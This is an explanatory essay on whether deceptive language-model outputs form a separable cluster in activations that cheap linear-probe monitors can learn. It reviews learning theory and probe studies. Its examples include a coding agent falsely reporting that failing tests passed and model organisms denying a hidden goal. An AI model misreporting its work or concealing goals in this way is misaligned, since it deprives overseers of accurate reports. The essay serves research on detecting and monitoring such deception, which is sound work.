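# Does deceptive behavior form a separable cluster that monitors can learn cheaply?

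## What would it mean for deception to form a cluster?

Deception detection in language models is the attempt to tell whether a model is misleading the person or system it answers. Many detectors use the text the model writes. Others use the long lists of numbers that the model computes while producing text, which users don't see. Researchers train small classifiers on these numbers to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. If the two kinds of response fell into distinct groups, a monitor could find the groups in unlabeled data and would need only a few labeled examples to learn which was which. Learning theorists call this condition the cluster assumption. Whether it holds for deception is mostly a matter for experiment, but researchers first need to define "deception" and "cluster", because loose enough definitions make the answer yes by default.

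### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector per token, called an activation. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose activations contain between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers. Each response therefore corresponds to a point, or a short trail of points, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

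A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, while the model itself stays frozen. The linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant and s the score. Training adjusts w and b until deceptive examples tend to score high and honest ones low, and the monitor then flags any response whose score exceeds a threshold. The vectors that score exactly at the threshold form a flat surface, which is the probe's boundary. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters, which is very few by the standards of the field. Since a response has many tokens, the monitor also needs a rule for combining them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,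 2026) describes the simplest rule, which averages the token scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes use only the last token.

Suppose each activation had just two numbers, and training gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A response with activation (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Suppose it is one of four deceptive responses, which score 9, 6, 5 and 2, and that ten honest responses score 8, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3.

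AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Here the deceptive response scores higher in 35 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest responses as more deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception.

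To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the operator first decides how many false alarms to tolerate, then sets the threshold to match. If the operator tolerates one false alarm per ten honest responses, a threshold of 4.5 catches three of the four deceptive ones, a recall of 75%. If the operator tolerates none, the threshold has to rise above 8 and recall drops to 25%. This drop is due to a single honest response that scored 8. Had it scored 4, recall without false alarms would have been 75%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 0.875 to 0.925. In real use, honest responses far outnumber deceptive ones, so researchers often set the false-positive limit at 1%, where recall and AUROC can differ widely. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs when its threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns.

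### The label depends on belief

Training and testing a probe both require someone to label which responses were deceptive. The text alone is often not enough to decide, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. From here on, a lie means a statement that a model asserts while believing it false, according to some stated test. Deception also includes misleading omissions and concealed aims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on a narrower target, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors and falsehoods with no intent to mislead, such as an actor's lines. The paper treats a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict the model's behavior.

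Hollinsworth and colleagues turn this into something an experimenter can apply. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

- the transcript contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call;
- the model reliably gives that answer once the experimenter removes a pressure or incentive to say otherwise;
- the model fits a training corpus well that it could fit only by internalizing the statement.

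A contextual falsehood is one that the transcript itself contradicts, as when a coding agent's test run reports three failures and the agent tells the user that every test passed. Any careful reader can label that, and the label holds whichever model produced the text. All other falsehoods are introspective, which means that labeling them requires knowledge of the model. Falsehoods about well-known facts fall in between. Nothing in the transcript shows that Paris is the capital of France, but any competent model can be presumed to know it. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrate the introspective case with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show some behavior. Both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one has it, so the same denial is a lie only when that model makes it.

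It can be hard to tell what a model believes, even when an experimenter has tried to instill the belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model that developers have fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to match the question to that answer with no sense of asserting anything false. Prompting raises the same problem. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini to give up that identity, and they read this as a real change of belief. On that reading, "I am Qwen" is an honest answer. With personas from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, one request to stop role-playing almost always brought back the usual identity.

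If half the "lies" in a dataset are sincere statements, their activations would probably sit among those of the honest answers, and an experimenter would conclude that lies and honest answers overlap even if a gap separates them. If the "lies" are really fiction, a clean gap may separate storytelling from ordinary answers rather than lies from honest answers. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model holds a belief it denies already amounts to detecting a lie, and nobody has removed this circularity. Test sets with verified labels therefore contain only lies that someone could expose by another method, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

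### The cluster assumption, and four claims inside it

The cluster assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, the study of methods that learn from a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled ones. Chapelle et al. (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, state that points in the same cluster, meaning a dense region of the data, probably belong to the same class. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, quotes an older version, in which two points should share a label if some path between them passes only through dense regions. The assumption implies that the boundary between classes lies in a sparse region, since a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster. Chapelle et al. illustrate this with handwritten digits. People rarely write the very elongated zero that is halfway between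 a 0 and a 1, so the data there is sparse.

The simplest way to use the assumption has two steps: find the clusters in the unlabeled data, then use the few labels to name each cluster. A class can span several clusters. Deception could form ten separate clusters and still satisfy the assumption, though a monitor would then need at least one label from each. The assumption may also be false for a given problem. Mey and Loog (2020) warn in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* that unlabeled data can then make a classifier worse than if it had been trained on the labeled examples alone.

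People who say that deception "forms a separable cluster" usually have more in mind than this. Their statement packs together four claims:

1. A boundary exists. Within one setting, some surface (for a linear probe, a flat one) has the honest responses on one side and the deceptive ones on the other.
2. The boundary runs through a gap. The region around it is sparse, and sparse enough to show up in unlabeled data.
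3. One boundary serves for every kind of deception, from a false answer to a trivia question to a concealed goal.
4. The boundary stays put when conditions change, for instance when prompts grow longer or further training alters the model.

Any of these can fail while others hold. The weakest claim is that a boundary exists, and on a small sample it means little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can separate up to 4,097 points in general position even if they are labeled at random, so only success on new examples counts as evidence. A gap with pure groups on either side guarantees a boundary, though it may be curved. A boundary can exist without a gap, so a high AUROC on labeled test data is evidence for a boundary but almost no evidence for a gap.

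Two examples in two dimensions show the difference between classes that are separable and classes that form clusters. In the first, activations spread evenly over a square ten units on a side. Height measures how far a response departs from what the model believes, from full candor at the bottom, through selective emphasis, to an outright lie at the top. The experimenter counts everything above 5 as deceptive, so a horizontal line at 5 separates the classes perfectly. Without labels, however, the points are uniform, and a clustering algorithm set to find two groups could just as well split them left from right. A few labels locate the boundary only roughly. If the highest honest example is at 3.2 and the lowest deceptive one is at 6.5, every horizontal line between them fits the labels equally well.

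In the second picture, the points form two tight clouds with empty space between them. The left cloud holds responses about cooking and the right one responses about medicine, and half the responses in each are deceptive. The gap is obvious without any labels, but it divides the responses by topic instead of by honesty. If an experimenter labels one point per cloud and draws an honest recipe and a deceptive diagnosis, the resulting monitor flags all of medicine and is right half the time. The deceptive points might still sit slightly higher than the honest ones inside each cloud, and a probe with enough labels could then find the horizontal line that clustering missed. There is some reason to worry that real activations resemble this case. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that a few components dominate the activations averaged over a response, and that the largest component tracks the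 response's length.

Whether a single boundary can separate all deception from honest behavior depends on how models produce deception. Smith and colleagues distinguish levels of deception using examples from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. They see no obvious reason for instinctive and strategic deception to have much in common inside a model, and by default they expect the simpler kinds to run on separate, special-purpose mechanisms. They also point out that a chess program may often play discovered attacks (moves that open a line for the piece behind) without any component that represents a discovered attack, because its search finds each one anew. If deception arose like that, the pattern in behavior would be real, but there might be no common internal feature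 for a probe to detect. They do not think this exact mechanism is very plausible for language models, but offer it as proof that a behavioral pattern can exist without a matching internal feature.

The claim that the boundary stays in the same place can be false even if all the other claims are true. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, although their probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception.

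### Cheap in which sense?

"Cheaply" has three meanings, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The best-established saving is in compute per monitored response. The monitored model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe for high-stakes conversations uses about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy. This figure assumes access to the model that wrote the text. A monitor that has to feed the text through a second model to obtain activations needs an extra pass, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that the usual compute advantage then does not directly apply.

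Training also takes little compute, at least for a linear probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) estimates that generating the example responses uses most of the compute, and that fitting the probe takes much less than extracting the activations.

Of the three costs, only labeling depends much on the cluster assumption. A gap between deceptive and honest examples could reduce the number someone has to label, but it wouldn't make the probe run faster. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, gives tens to hundreds of labeled examples as the usual requirement for a linear probe, while Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labeled transcripts for their probes, which also take little compute to run. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable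 With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect developers to have plenty of examples of good behavior but only a handful of misbehavior.

Some labels also take more work than others. An annotator can label a contextual falsehood after one careful reading, and the label applies to every other model. Labeling an introspective falsehood can require a separate experiment. To establish what a model believed about a multiple-choice question, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the question ten times without pressure and kept it only if all ten answers agreed. They then sampled the pressured version up to sixteen times to get one honest and one deceptive answer, and they had to repeat the procedure for each model.

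## What does learning theory promise if the clusters exist?

Learning theorists have calculated that if the clusters are clean, well separated and similar in size, a monitor's error falls exponentially with the number of labels, and ten or so labels can be enough. The size condition is a problem for detecting deception, because the deceptive responses of a model that rarely deceives would form a very small cluster.

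### Unlabeled data needs a link to the labels

Unlabeled activations show where responses lie, but not which of them are deceptive. Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, set out when they are no help at all. Suppose that a learner, before seeing any data, treats the distribution of the inputs and the rule that labels them as independent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(rule | labeled and unlabeled data) = P(rule | labeled data).

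Adding a million unlabeled inputs doesn't change the learner's beliefs about the rule that assigns labels. To benefit from them, the learner has to assume in advance that the arrangement of the inputs is related to the labels.

Mey and Loog describe a related argument that the distribution of the inputs can carry information about the labels when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, but not when the input causes the label. Deception fits either case, because an aim to mislead may shape the activations, or the activations may produce the text that makes a response deceptive. So we can't tell from this argument whether unlabeled activations are useful.

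The cluster assumption links the density of the data to its labels. Seeger states it in terms of paths through dense regions. Rigollet could not use that version in proofs, because labels can be partly random and "relatively high" density had no exact meaning. Let η(x) be the probability that a response with activation x is deceptive. The best possible classifier labels x deceptive when η(x) is at least 1/2, and honest otherwise. For a chosen density level λ, the clusters are the connected pieces of the region where the data is at least that dense, after technical cleaning that cuts thin threads and merges pieces lying very close together. Rigollet's cluster assumption is that the best classifier gives the same label to every point in a cluster.

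The assumption allows a cluster to contain both honest and deceptive responses, as long as the best label is the same throughout. If 30% of the responses in every part of a cluster are deceptive, the best label is "honest" everywhere in it, so the assumption holds even though the best classifier misses every deceptive response there. An operator who is more concerned about misses than false alarms can use a threshold below 1/2, but the best label at that threshold must then also be constant on each cluster.

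### How fast the error falls

In the easiest case, the learner already knows the clusters and has labels for n random responses. Rigollet's classifier takes a majority vote among the labeled examples in each cluster and gives the winning label to the whole cluster. A vote goes wrong only if the sample happens to be lopsided against the true majority, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Rigollet measures excess error, meaning error beyond what the best classifier would make, and proves that

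excess error on the clusters ≤ 2 Σ δ_j exp(−n δ_j² / 2).

Here δ_j is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over cluster j, multiplied by the cluster's share of all responses. It equals that share if the cluster is pure, and 0 if both labels are equally likely for every response in the cluster.

For two pure clusters of equal size, the bound is 2 exp(−n/8), which is 0.57 for 10 labels, 0.004 for 50 and less than 0.00001 for 100. Six more labels always halve it. Bounds for ordinary supervised learning typically fall like 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many labels. At best they fall roughly like 1/n. Mey and Loog point out that the exponential rate depends on clear majorities. If a cluster holds half of all responses and 51% of the responses in it are deceptive, its δ_j is 0.01. The bound then guarantees a reliable vote only after tens of thousands of labels, although a wrong vote would add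 just one percentage point of error.

In practice, a learner must first find the clusters from m unlabeled examples. Rigollet's procedure estimates the dense region, splits it into pieces and takes a majority vote among the labels in each piece. Estimating the clusters adds an error term that shrinks only as a power of m. Rigollet treats this term as negligible because unlabeled examples are usually plentiful, but Mey and Loog note that m must grow exponentially with the number of labels, n, for the total error to keep falling exponentially. If the extra term were 1/√m, matching exp(−n/8) would take about 270,000 unlabeled responses at 50 labels and about 70 billion at 100. An operator who accepts an error of a fraction of a percent would need far fewer than 70 billion.

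Rigollet proves that unlabeled data doesn't improve the rate at which error falls outside the clusters. The cluster assumption places no condition on labels in sparse regions, so knowing where the inputs lie there doesn't help predict their labels. If a tenth of all responses lie outside the clusters, the error on that tenth falls at the ordinary slow rate and soon makes up most of the total error. Rigollet suggests marking such points as "rejected" and either leaving them to a classifier that uses only labeled data or not classifying them.

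Rare deception could easily end up among the rejected points. A group that contains one response in 10,000 is dense only if it occupies a very small volume. Lowering λ might include the group, but it might also merge clusters that have different labels. Rigollet acknowledges that in many real datasets no single density level reveals all the clusters.

### How wide the gap has to be

Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data* (2008), studied what happens as the gap between clusters, γ, gets wider or narrower. If n points are spread over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, neighbors are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. A gap narrower than this looks like the ordinary space between two neighbors, so the sample can't reveal it. For separated clusters, leaving out constants and logarithms, unlabeled data helps when

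m^(−1/d) < γ < n^(−1/d).

With n labeled and m unlabeled examples in d dimensions, unlabeled data helps when the gap between clusters is between m^(−1/d) and n^(−1/d). The labeled examples are enough to reveal a wider gap, and even the unlabeled ones are too sparse to reveal a narrower one. On a square with 100 labeled points and a million unlabeled ones, unlabeled data helps for gaps between 0.001 and 0.1.

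This result partly explains why earlier theorists seemed to disagree about whether unlabeled data helps. With enough labels, a learner can detect any fixed gap, and unlabeled data then no longer makes error fall at a faster rate. Unlabeled data helps while labels are few, as they are for someone building a deception monitor, and the benefit can be large. In a simple two-class case, Singh and colleagues find that error falls exponentially in n for a learner with enough unlabeled data. Without unlabeled data, the guaranteed error can't fall faster than n^(−1/d) while the gap is too narrow to detect from the labeled sample.

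Unlabeled data can help even when the clusters overlap, because in this model the density jumps at the edge of the overlap and the jump shows up in a large sample. If activations thin out gradually, their density would have no such jump.

The number of dimensions is a more serious problem. The table gives n^(−1/d) and m^(−1/d) for the same two samples.

| Dimensions | Spacing of 100 labeled points | Spacing of 1,000,000 unlabeled points |
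|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a million points are hardly closer together than a hundred, so unlabeled data helps only for a very narrow range of gaps between clusters. In *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, Epstein and Meir (2019) propose first compressing the inputs with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. They show that if the autoencoder reconstructs new inputs well, the compressed data keeps reasonably good clusters.

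Real activations don't fill their space evenly, so the table's last row is probably too pessimistic. But compressing them tends to preserve whatever varies most, which may be the length of a response rather than its honesty. Compression could therefore erase a narrow gap between honest and deceptive responses.

The results above apply to learners whose boundaries can take almost any shape, but a linear probe's boundary must be flat. If the gap is wide compared with the spread of the data, margin bounds limit how many labels the probe needs, even without unlabeled data.

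### Without the assumption

Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), studied a learner with unlimited unlabeled data, which therefore knows the input distribution exactly. They assumed nothing about how the labels relate to that distribution. The learner had to find a threshold on a line, with one class on each side. Their bounds show that 300 labels are enough without unlabeled data, and 185 with it, for an error below 1% with 95% confidence. As the required confidence rises, the saving approaches one half, and they prove that no method can save noticeably more.

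The proof works by stretching the dense parts of the line and squeezing the sparse ones, which turns any smooth distribution into an even one while keeping every threshold a threshold. In the worst case, then, finding a threshold is exactly as hard in data with two obvious clumps as in evenly spread data. The clumps help only a learner that can rule out a threshold through the middle of a clump.

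Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any family of boundaries the saving in labels is at most a constant factor. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, found a family for which this is false, but they also proved a slightly weaker version for every family with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can split in every possible way. Mey and Loog report that in this version the limit on the saving grows with the VC dimension, which is 4,097 for flat boundaries in 4,096 dimensions. So the theory allows a linear probe to save many labels but doesn't show that it would. Even if Rigollet's cluster assumption holds, Ben-David and colleagues argue that the saving is at most a factor of d, which for activations is again in the thousands.

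*When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019), which Mey and Loog summarize, shows that the benefit of unlabeled data depends heavily on the link between inputs and labels. If any labeling of the inputs is possible, unlabeled data saves at most a constant factor under mild conditions. The paper also constructs an example in which the input distribution completely determines the best classifier. In that example, a learner who knows the distribution makes no errors from the start, while the error of a learner who doesn't know it falls like 1/√n.

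Even when each class looks like a cluster, the best boundary between them may not lie where the data is sparsest. Ben-David and colleagues give examples in which each class follows its own bell curve. When the curves are equally wide and their centers are two standard deviations apart, the combined data has a single peak, and the best boundary runs through it. When one curve is twice as wide as the other and the centers are further apart, the combined data has two peaks with a dip between them, but a learner that puts the boundary in the dip makes about a quarter more errors than one that puts it in the best place.

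They add that there is no reliable way to check whether the usual assumptions hold for a given problem. A partial remedy is to hold back some labeled examples and see whether using the unlabeled data improves predictions on them. Mey and Loog describe a method for predicting numerical values that does this with little downside. For a deception monitor, however, the held-back examples would have to include deceptive ones.

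### Counting the labels

When the clusters are pure and the learner knows them, the number of labels needed is easy to work out. Let p_j be cluster j's share of all responses, and suppose someone labels n responses at random. Each label misses cluster j with probability 1 − p_j, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p_j)^n. A single label is enough to name a pure cluster. The expected share of responses in clusters that still have no name is therefore

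Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n.

With two equal clusters, the expected share of responses in a cluster with no label is (1/2)^n after n random labels, or about 0.001 after 10. Both clusters receive a label in 511 of 512 attempts on average. In the remaining one, half of all responses belong to the unlabeled cluster. With ten equal clusters, the expected share is 0.9^n, which falls to about 0.001 after 66 labels. These label counts are very small by the standards of supervised learning, and they are the best case for a monitor that learns from few labels.

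Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive and that the rest form a single honest cluster. After 10 labels, the expected share of responses in a cluster with no label is about 0.0001, ten times smaller than for the equal clusters. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, all ten labels are "honest". A monitor that then treats everything as honest is wrong once in 10,000 responses and catches no deception. Recall is therefore a better measure here than average error, the quantity in these theorems.

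The chance of finding at least one deceptive response among n random ones is 1 − 0.9999^n. It reaches 95% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

Labeling 30,000 responses at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours and yields about three deceptive examples on average. If the annotators wrongly mark 1% of honest responses as deceptive, they will also produce about 300 false examples. Rigollet's general bound gives a much higher figure because it also covers noisy clusters. Its exponential factor for the deceptive cluster falls to 0.05 only at about 600 million labels.

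If the clusters are known, labeling at random is wasteful, because an annotator could label one response from each of the two clusters and stop. But the deceptive cluster is unlikely to be the only small one. Unusual languages, topics and formats may form clusters of the same size, and if each contains one response in 10,000, there could be up to 10,000 of them. An annotator who labels one response per cluster might have to label thousands before reaching the deceptive one, assuming it appears as a separate cluster in the unlabeled data.

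### Eliciting deception on purpose

An experimenter can avoid most of this extra labeling by producing deceptive responses deliberately, for example by instructing a model to lie, putting it under pressure, or training a model organism. Half of the labeled examples can then be deceptive, and in the simple case of two clusters, about ten labels are enough again.

The theorems, however, assume that the labeled examples come from the same distribution as the responses the monitor will be used on, and elicited examples don't. Let q be the share of elicited examples that fall in the same cluster as natural deception. If q is 10%, then 29 elicited examples give a 95% chance that at least one falls in that cluster. Random labeling would need roughly a thousand times as many. If q is zero, no number of elicited examples is enough. Elicited examples could also fall in a cluster of harmless responses,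 such as fiction, which the monitor would then flag.

If the elicited lies form a cluster of their own, a monitor can catch all of them and miss every natural one, and tests on more elicited examples can't reveal the problem. A linear probe can still detect natural deception that forms a different cluster if it falls on the same side of the probe's boundary as the elicited examples, but the cluster assumption doesn't guarantee that it will.

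Experimenters can partly check their elicited examples against unlabeled traffic. If no natural responses lie near the examples, the examples have not identified a natural cluster. If some do, an annotator can label a few of them to see whether they are deceptive. This check misses natural deception in clusters that the elicited examples didn't reach. If such deception makes up one in 10,000 responses, finding an example by random labeling takes 10,000 labels on average.

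## Are honest and deceptive activations separable within one setting?

If an experimenter elicits honest and deceptive responses in a consistent way on one kind of task, a small classifier can usually tell new examples apart far better than chance. In some experiments it makes almost no mistakes. This shows that a boundary exists, but not that a gap separates the two groups or that the boundary has anything to do with deception.

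### What a wide margin guarantees

A probe's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. The oldest guarantee about margins concerns the perceptron, a procedure from 1958 that trains a linear classifier one example at a time. The perceptron starts with every weight at zero and changes the weights only when it misclassifies an example. It adds the example's vector to the weights if the example is deceptive and subtracts it if the example is honest.

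Suppose that no activation is longer than R, and that some flat boundary through the origin separates the classes with a margin of at least γ. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron then makes at most

(R/γ)²

mistakes, no matter how many examples it sees or in what order. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which estimates the length of the weight vector after M mistakes in two ways. Every correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction that points straight across the good boundary, so the length is at least Mγ. But a correction happens only when the weights point away from the side where the example belongs, so it adds at most R² to the squared length, and the length is at most R√M. Both can be true only if M is at most (R/γ)².

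This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the margin is a fifth of R, the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes, whether each activation contains two numbers or 8,192.

A limit on mistakes during training also limits the error on new examples. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) derives one such bound. Take n labeled activations of length at most 1 that some boundary separates with margin γ, and let K = 2/γ². If n is greater than 2K, then with probability 1 − δ the perceptron's error on new examples is at most

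2 (K ln 4 + 2 ln(K + 2) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − 2K).

About 760 labels guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence when the margin is 0.5, and about 3,300 do when it is 0.2. These are worst-case figures, and a probe on typical data may need far fewer.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a bound that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor. When every training example clears the margin, the error is at most a constant times

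ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

This bound does not depend on the dimension either. It applies only if γ is at least 1/√n, and when γ equals 1/√n, the bound's first term is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### A margin that random labels also have

A simple example shows why 1/√n is the point where the guarantee disappears. Take n vectors of length 1, each at right angles to all the others, and label them by coin flips, with y = +1 for "deceptive" and y = −1 for "honest". The weight vector

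w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / √n

has length 1. Its score on the i-th example is yᵢ/√n, because all the other terms vanish. Every example therefore lies on its correct side with a margin of 1/√n, whatever the labels.

For 200 examples, this margin is about 0.07 and Novikoff's bound is 200 mistakes, so the perceptron may get every example wrong once. After training on 199 examples, it still gives the last one a score of exactly zero, which favors neither label.

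High-dimensional data can come close to this example. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so 200 random vectors are nearly at right angles. A probe that separates 200 training examples with a margin of 7% of their length may therefore have done no better than it would on random labels. The random-label margin shrinks as the training set grows, to about 3% at 1,000 examples, whereas the margin from a real gap should level off. Experimenters could check whether the margin levels off, but they rarely report margins.

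Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points between two labels. Four points in a plane, no three of them in a line, have 16 possible labelings, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labelings give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. When there are more points than adjustable parameters in the boundary, it cannot produce every labeling. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that with twice as many points as parameters, a flat boundary can produce exactly half of all labelings. As more points are added, that share falls toward zero.

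By Cover's formula, a linear probe with 4,097 parameters can perfectly separate half of all possible labelings of 8,194 examples. The share drops from more than 99.99% at 7,800 examples to less than one in 100,000 at 8,600. Many deception datasets fall below this range, so a probe would be expected to separate the training set perfectly even if the labels were meaningless.

Cover's theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out data confined to a smaller subspace. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that the count still applies to such data, with the subspace's dimension. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends it to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces. Half of all labelings are then separable when the number of examples is twice the smallest number of dimensions that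 any piece spans. If activations spanned only 100 directions, random labels would usually stop being separable at about 200 examples, so separating 1,000 would be hard to explain by chance.

Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, estimated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. The effective rank was between 60 and 235 across the layers of two Gemma 2 models, and close to 1 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A probe can still use small differences in the remaining directions, especially if the experimenter first rescales every coordinate to the same spread, so an effective rank of 100 doesn't mean that Cover's count applies with 100 dimensions.

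Cover also calculated how often a new point's label remains ambiguous when a boundary fits all the training labels. Here, a point is ambiguous if one such boundary puts it on the honest side and another puts it on the deceptive side. In high dimensions, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are more than two training examples per parameter. At ten examples per parameter, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

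The choice of boundary also matters in practice. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared two ways of choosing one for a related task, telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. On test prompts from the same benchmarks as the training data, fitted linear boundaries had an average AUROC of 0.954 across nine models, against 0.911 for a simpler method based on the difference between class averages. But the simpler method separated prompts more reliably on the hardest benchmarks when they were left out of training.

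### What held-out tests and shuffled labels can rule out

Besides testing a probe on new examples, researchers often check it by training the same probe on random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) traces this practice to Hewitt and Liang, who showed that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the activations encode and what the probe can learn by itself. The paper also cites a survey by Belinkov to caution that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control, and that a probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that layer and token.

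*To See or To Please* (2026) provides a clear example from outside deception research. Its probes could tell whether a vision-language model had received a usable image, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so 0.5 is chance.) When the experimenters randomly labeled 1,000 of the with-image activations, held-out accuracy averaged 0.48 to 0.49, and no layer of any of the three models exceeded 0.53. The maximum matters because researchers often report the best of several dozen layers, which will look better than chance by luck alone.

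Shuffled labels are a limited check, however. Random labels have no connection to topic, length or wording, so the control stays at chance even if one of these perfectly predicts the real labels. The control can also miss a leak between training and test data. Zolfaghari found that some short or formulaic answers produced identical activations, and that cross-validation had split some of these copies between the training and test data. The probe could then score well by recognizing copies. Shuffling labels example by example gives the copies unrelated labels, so the control stays at chance despite the leak. Zolfaghari fixed the leak by keeping all copies of an activation on the same side of the split.

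### Lies on instruction

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known deception probe. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it and describe its design. The training data combines simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The experimenter cuts off the last five words of each statement and trains a linear probe on a single layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens. Because the statements are the same under both instructions, the probe can only distinguish the two cases by what the instruction changed inside the model.

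The monitor scores a new response by averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens in the response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the Alpaca answers, instead of averaging the scores within each answer and taking the 99th percentile of those averages. With this corrected, recall on a test set of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

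Recall can fall only if the correct threshold is higher, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca answers. Short answers are one possible reason. For example, 97 honest answers might have 100 tokens each, all scoring 1, while three other honest answers have two tokens each, all scoring 6. The high-scoring tokens would make up less than 0.1% of the pool, so the 99th percentile of token scores would be 1. A threshold just above 1 would flag all three short answers, making the real false-positive rate 3%.

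The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, which involves no threshold. Recall of 73.2% at 1% false positives is also far better than chance, especially for a probe trained on simple facts and tested on role-play. So there is still good evidence of a boundary between honest and deceptive activations, but much less that a monitor could use it to catch almost every deceptive response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, changed recall a great deal.

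Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Accuracy ranged from 0.64 for Qwen3-4B to 0.95 for three larger models, and the probe tended to be more accurate on more capable models.

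Even after extensive tuning of training data, probe type and other settings, the best single-layer detector for GLM-5.1 reached only 0.91, short of perfect detection. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels, because an instruction to play a role can change what the model believes. Others may come from thresholds that suit Alpaca but not trivia. Honest and deceptive activations may also overlap.

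### Models trained to give wrong answers

Zolfaghari's experiment produced the cleanest separation. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one variant on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and another on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zolfaghari then used a linear probe to distinguish the two variants' activations, with up to 800 examples from each. In four of the five models, held-out AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers.

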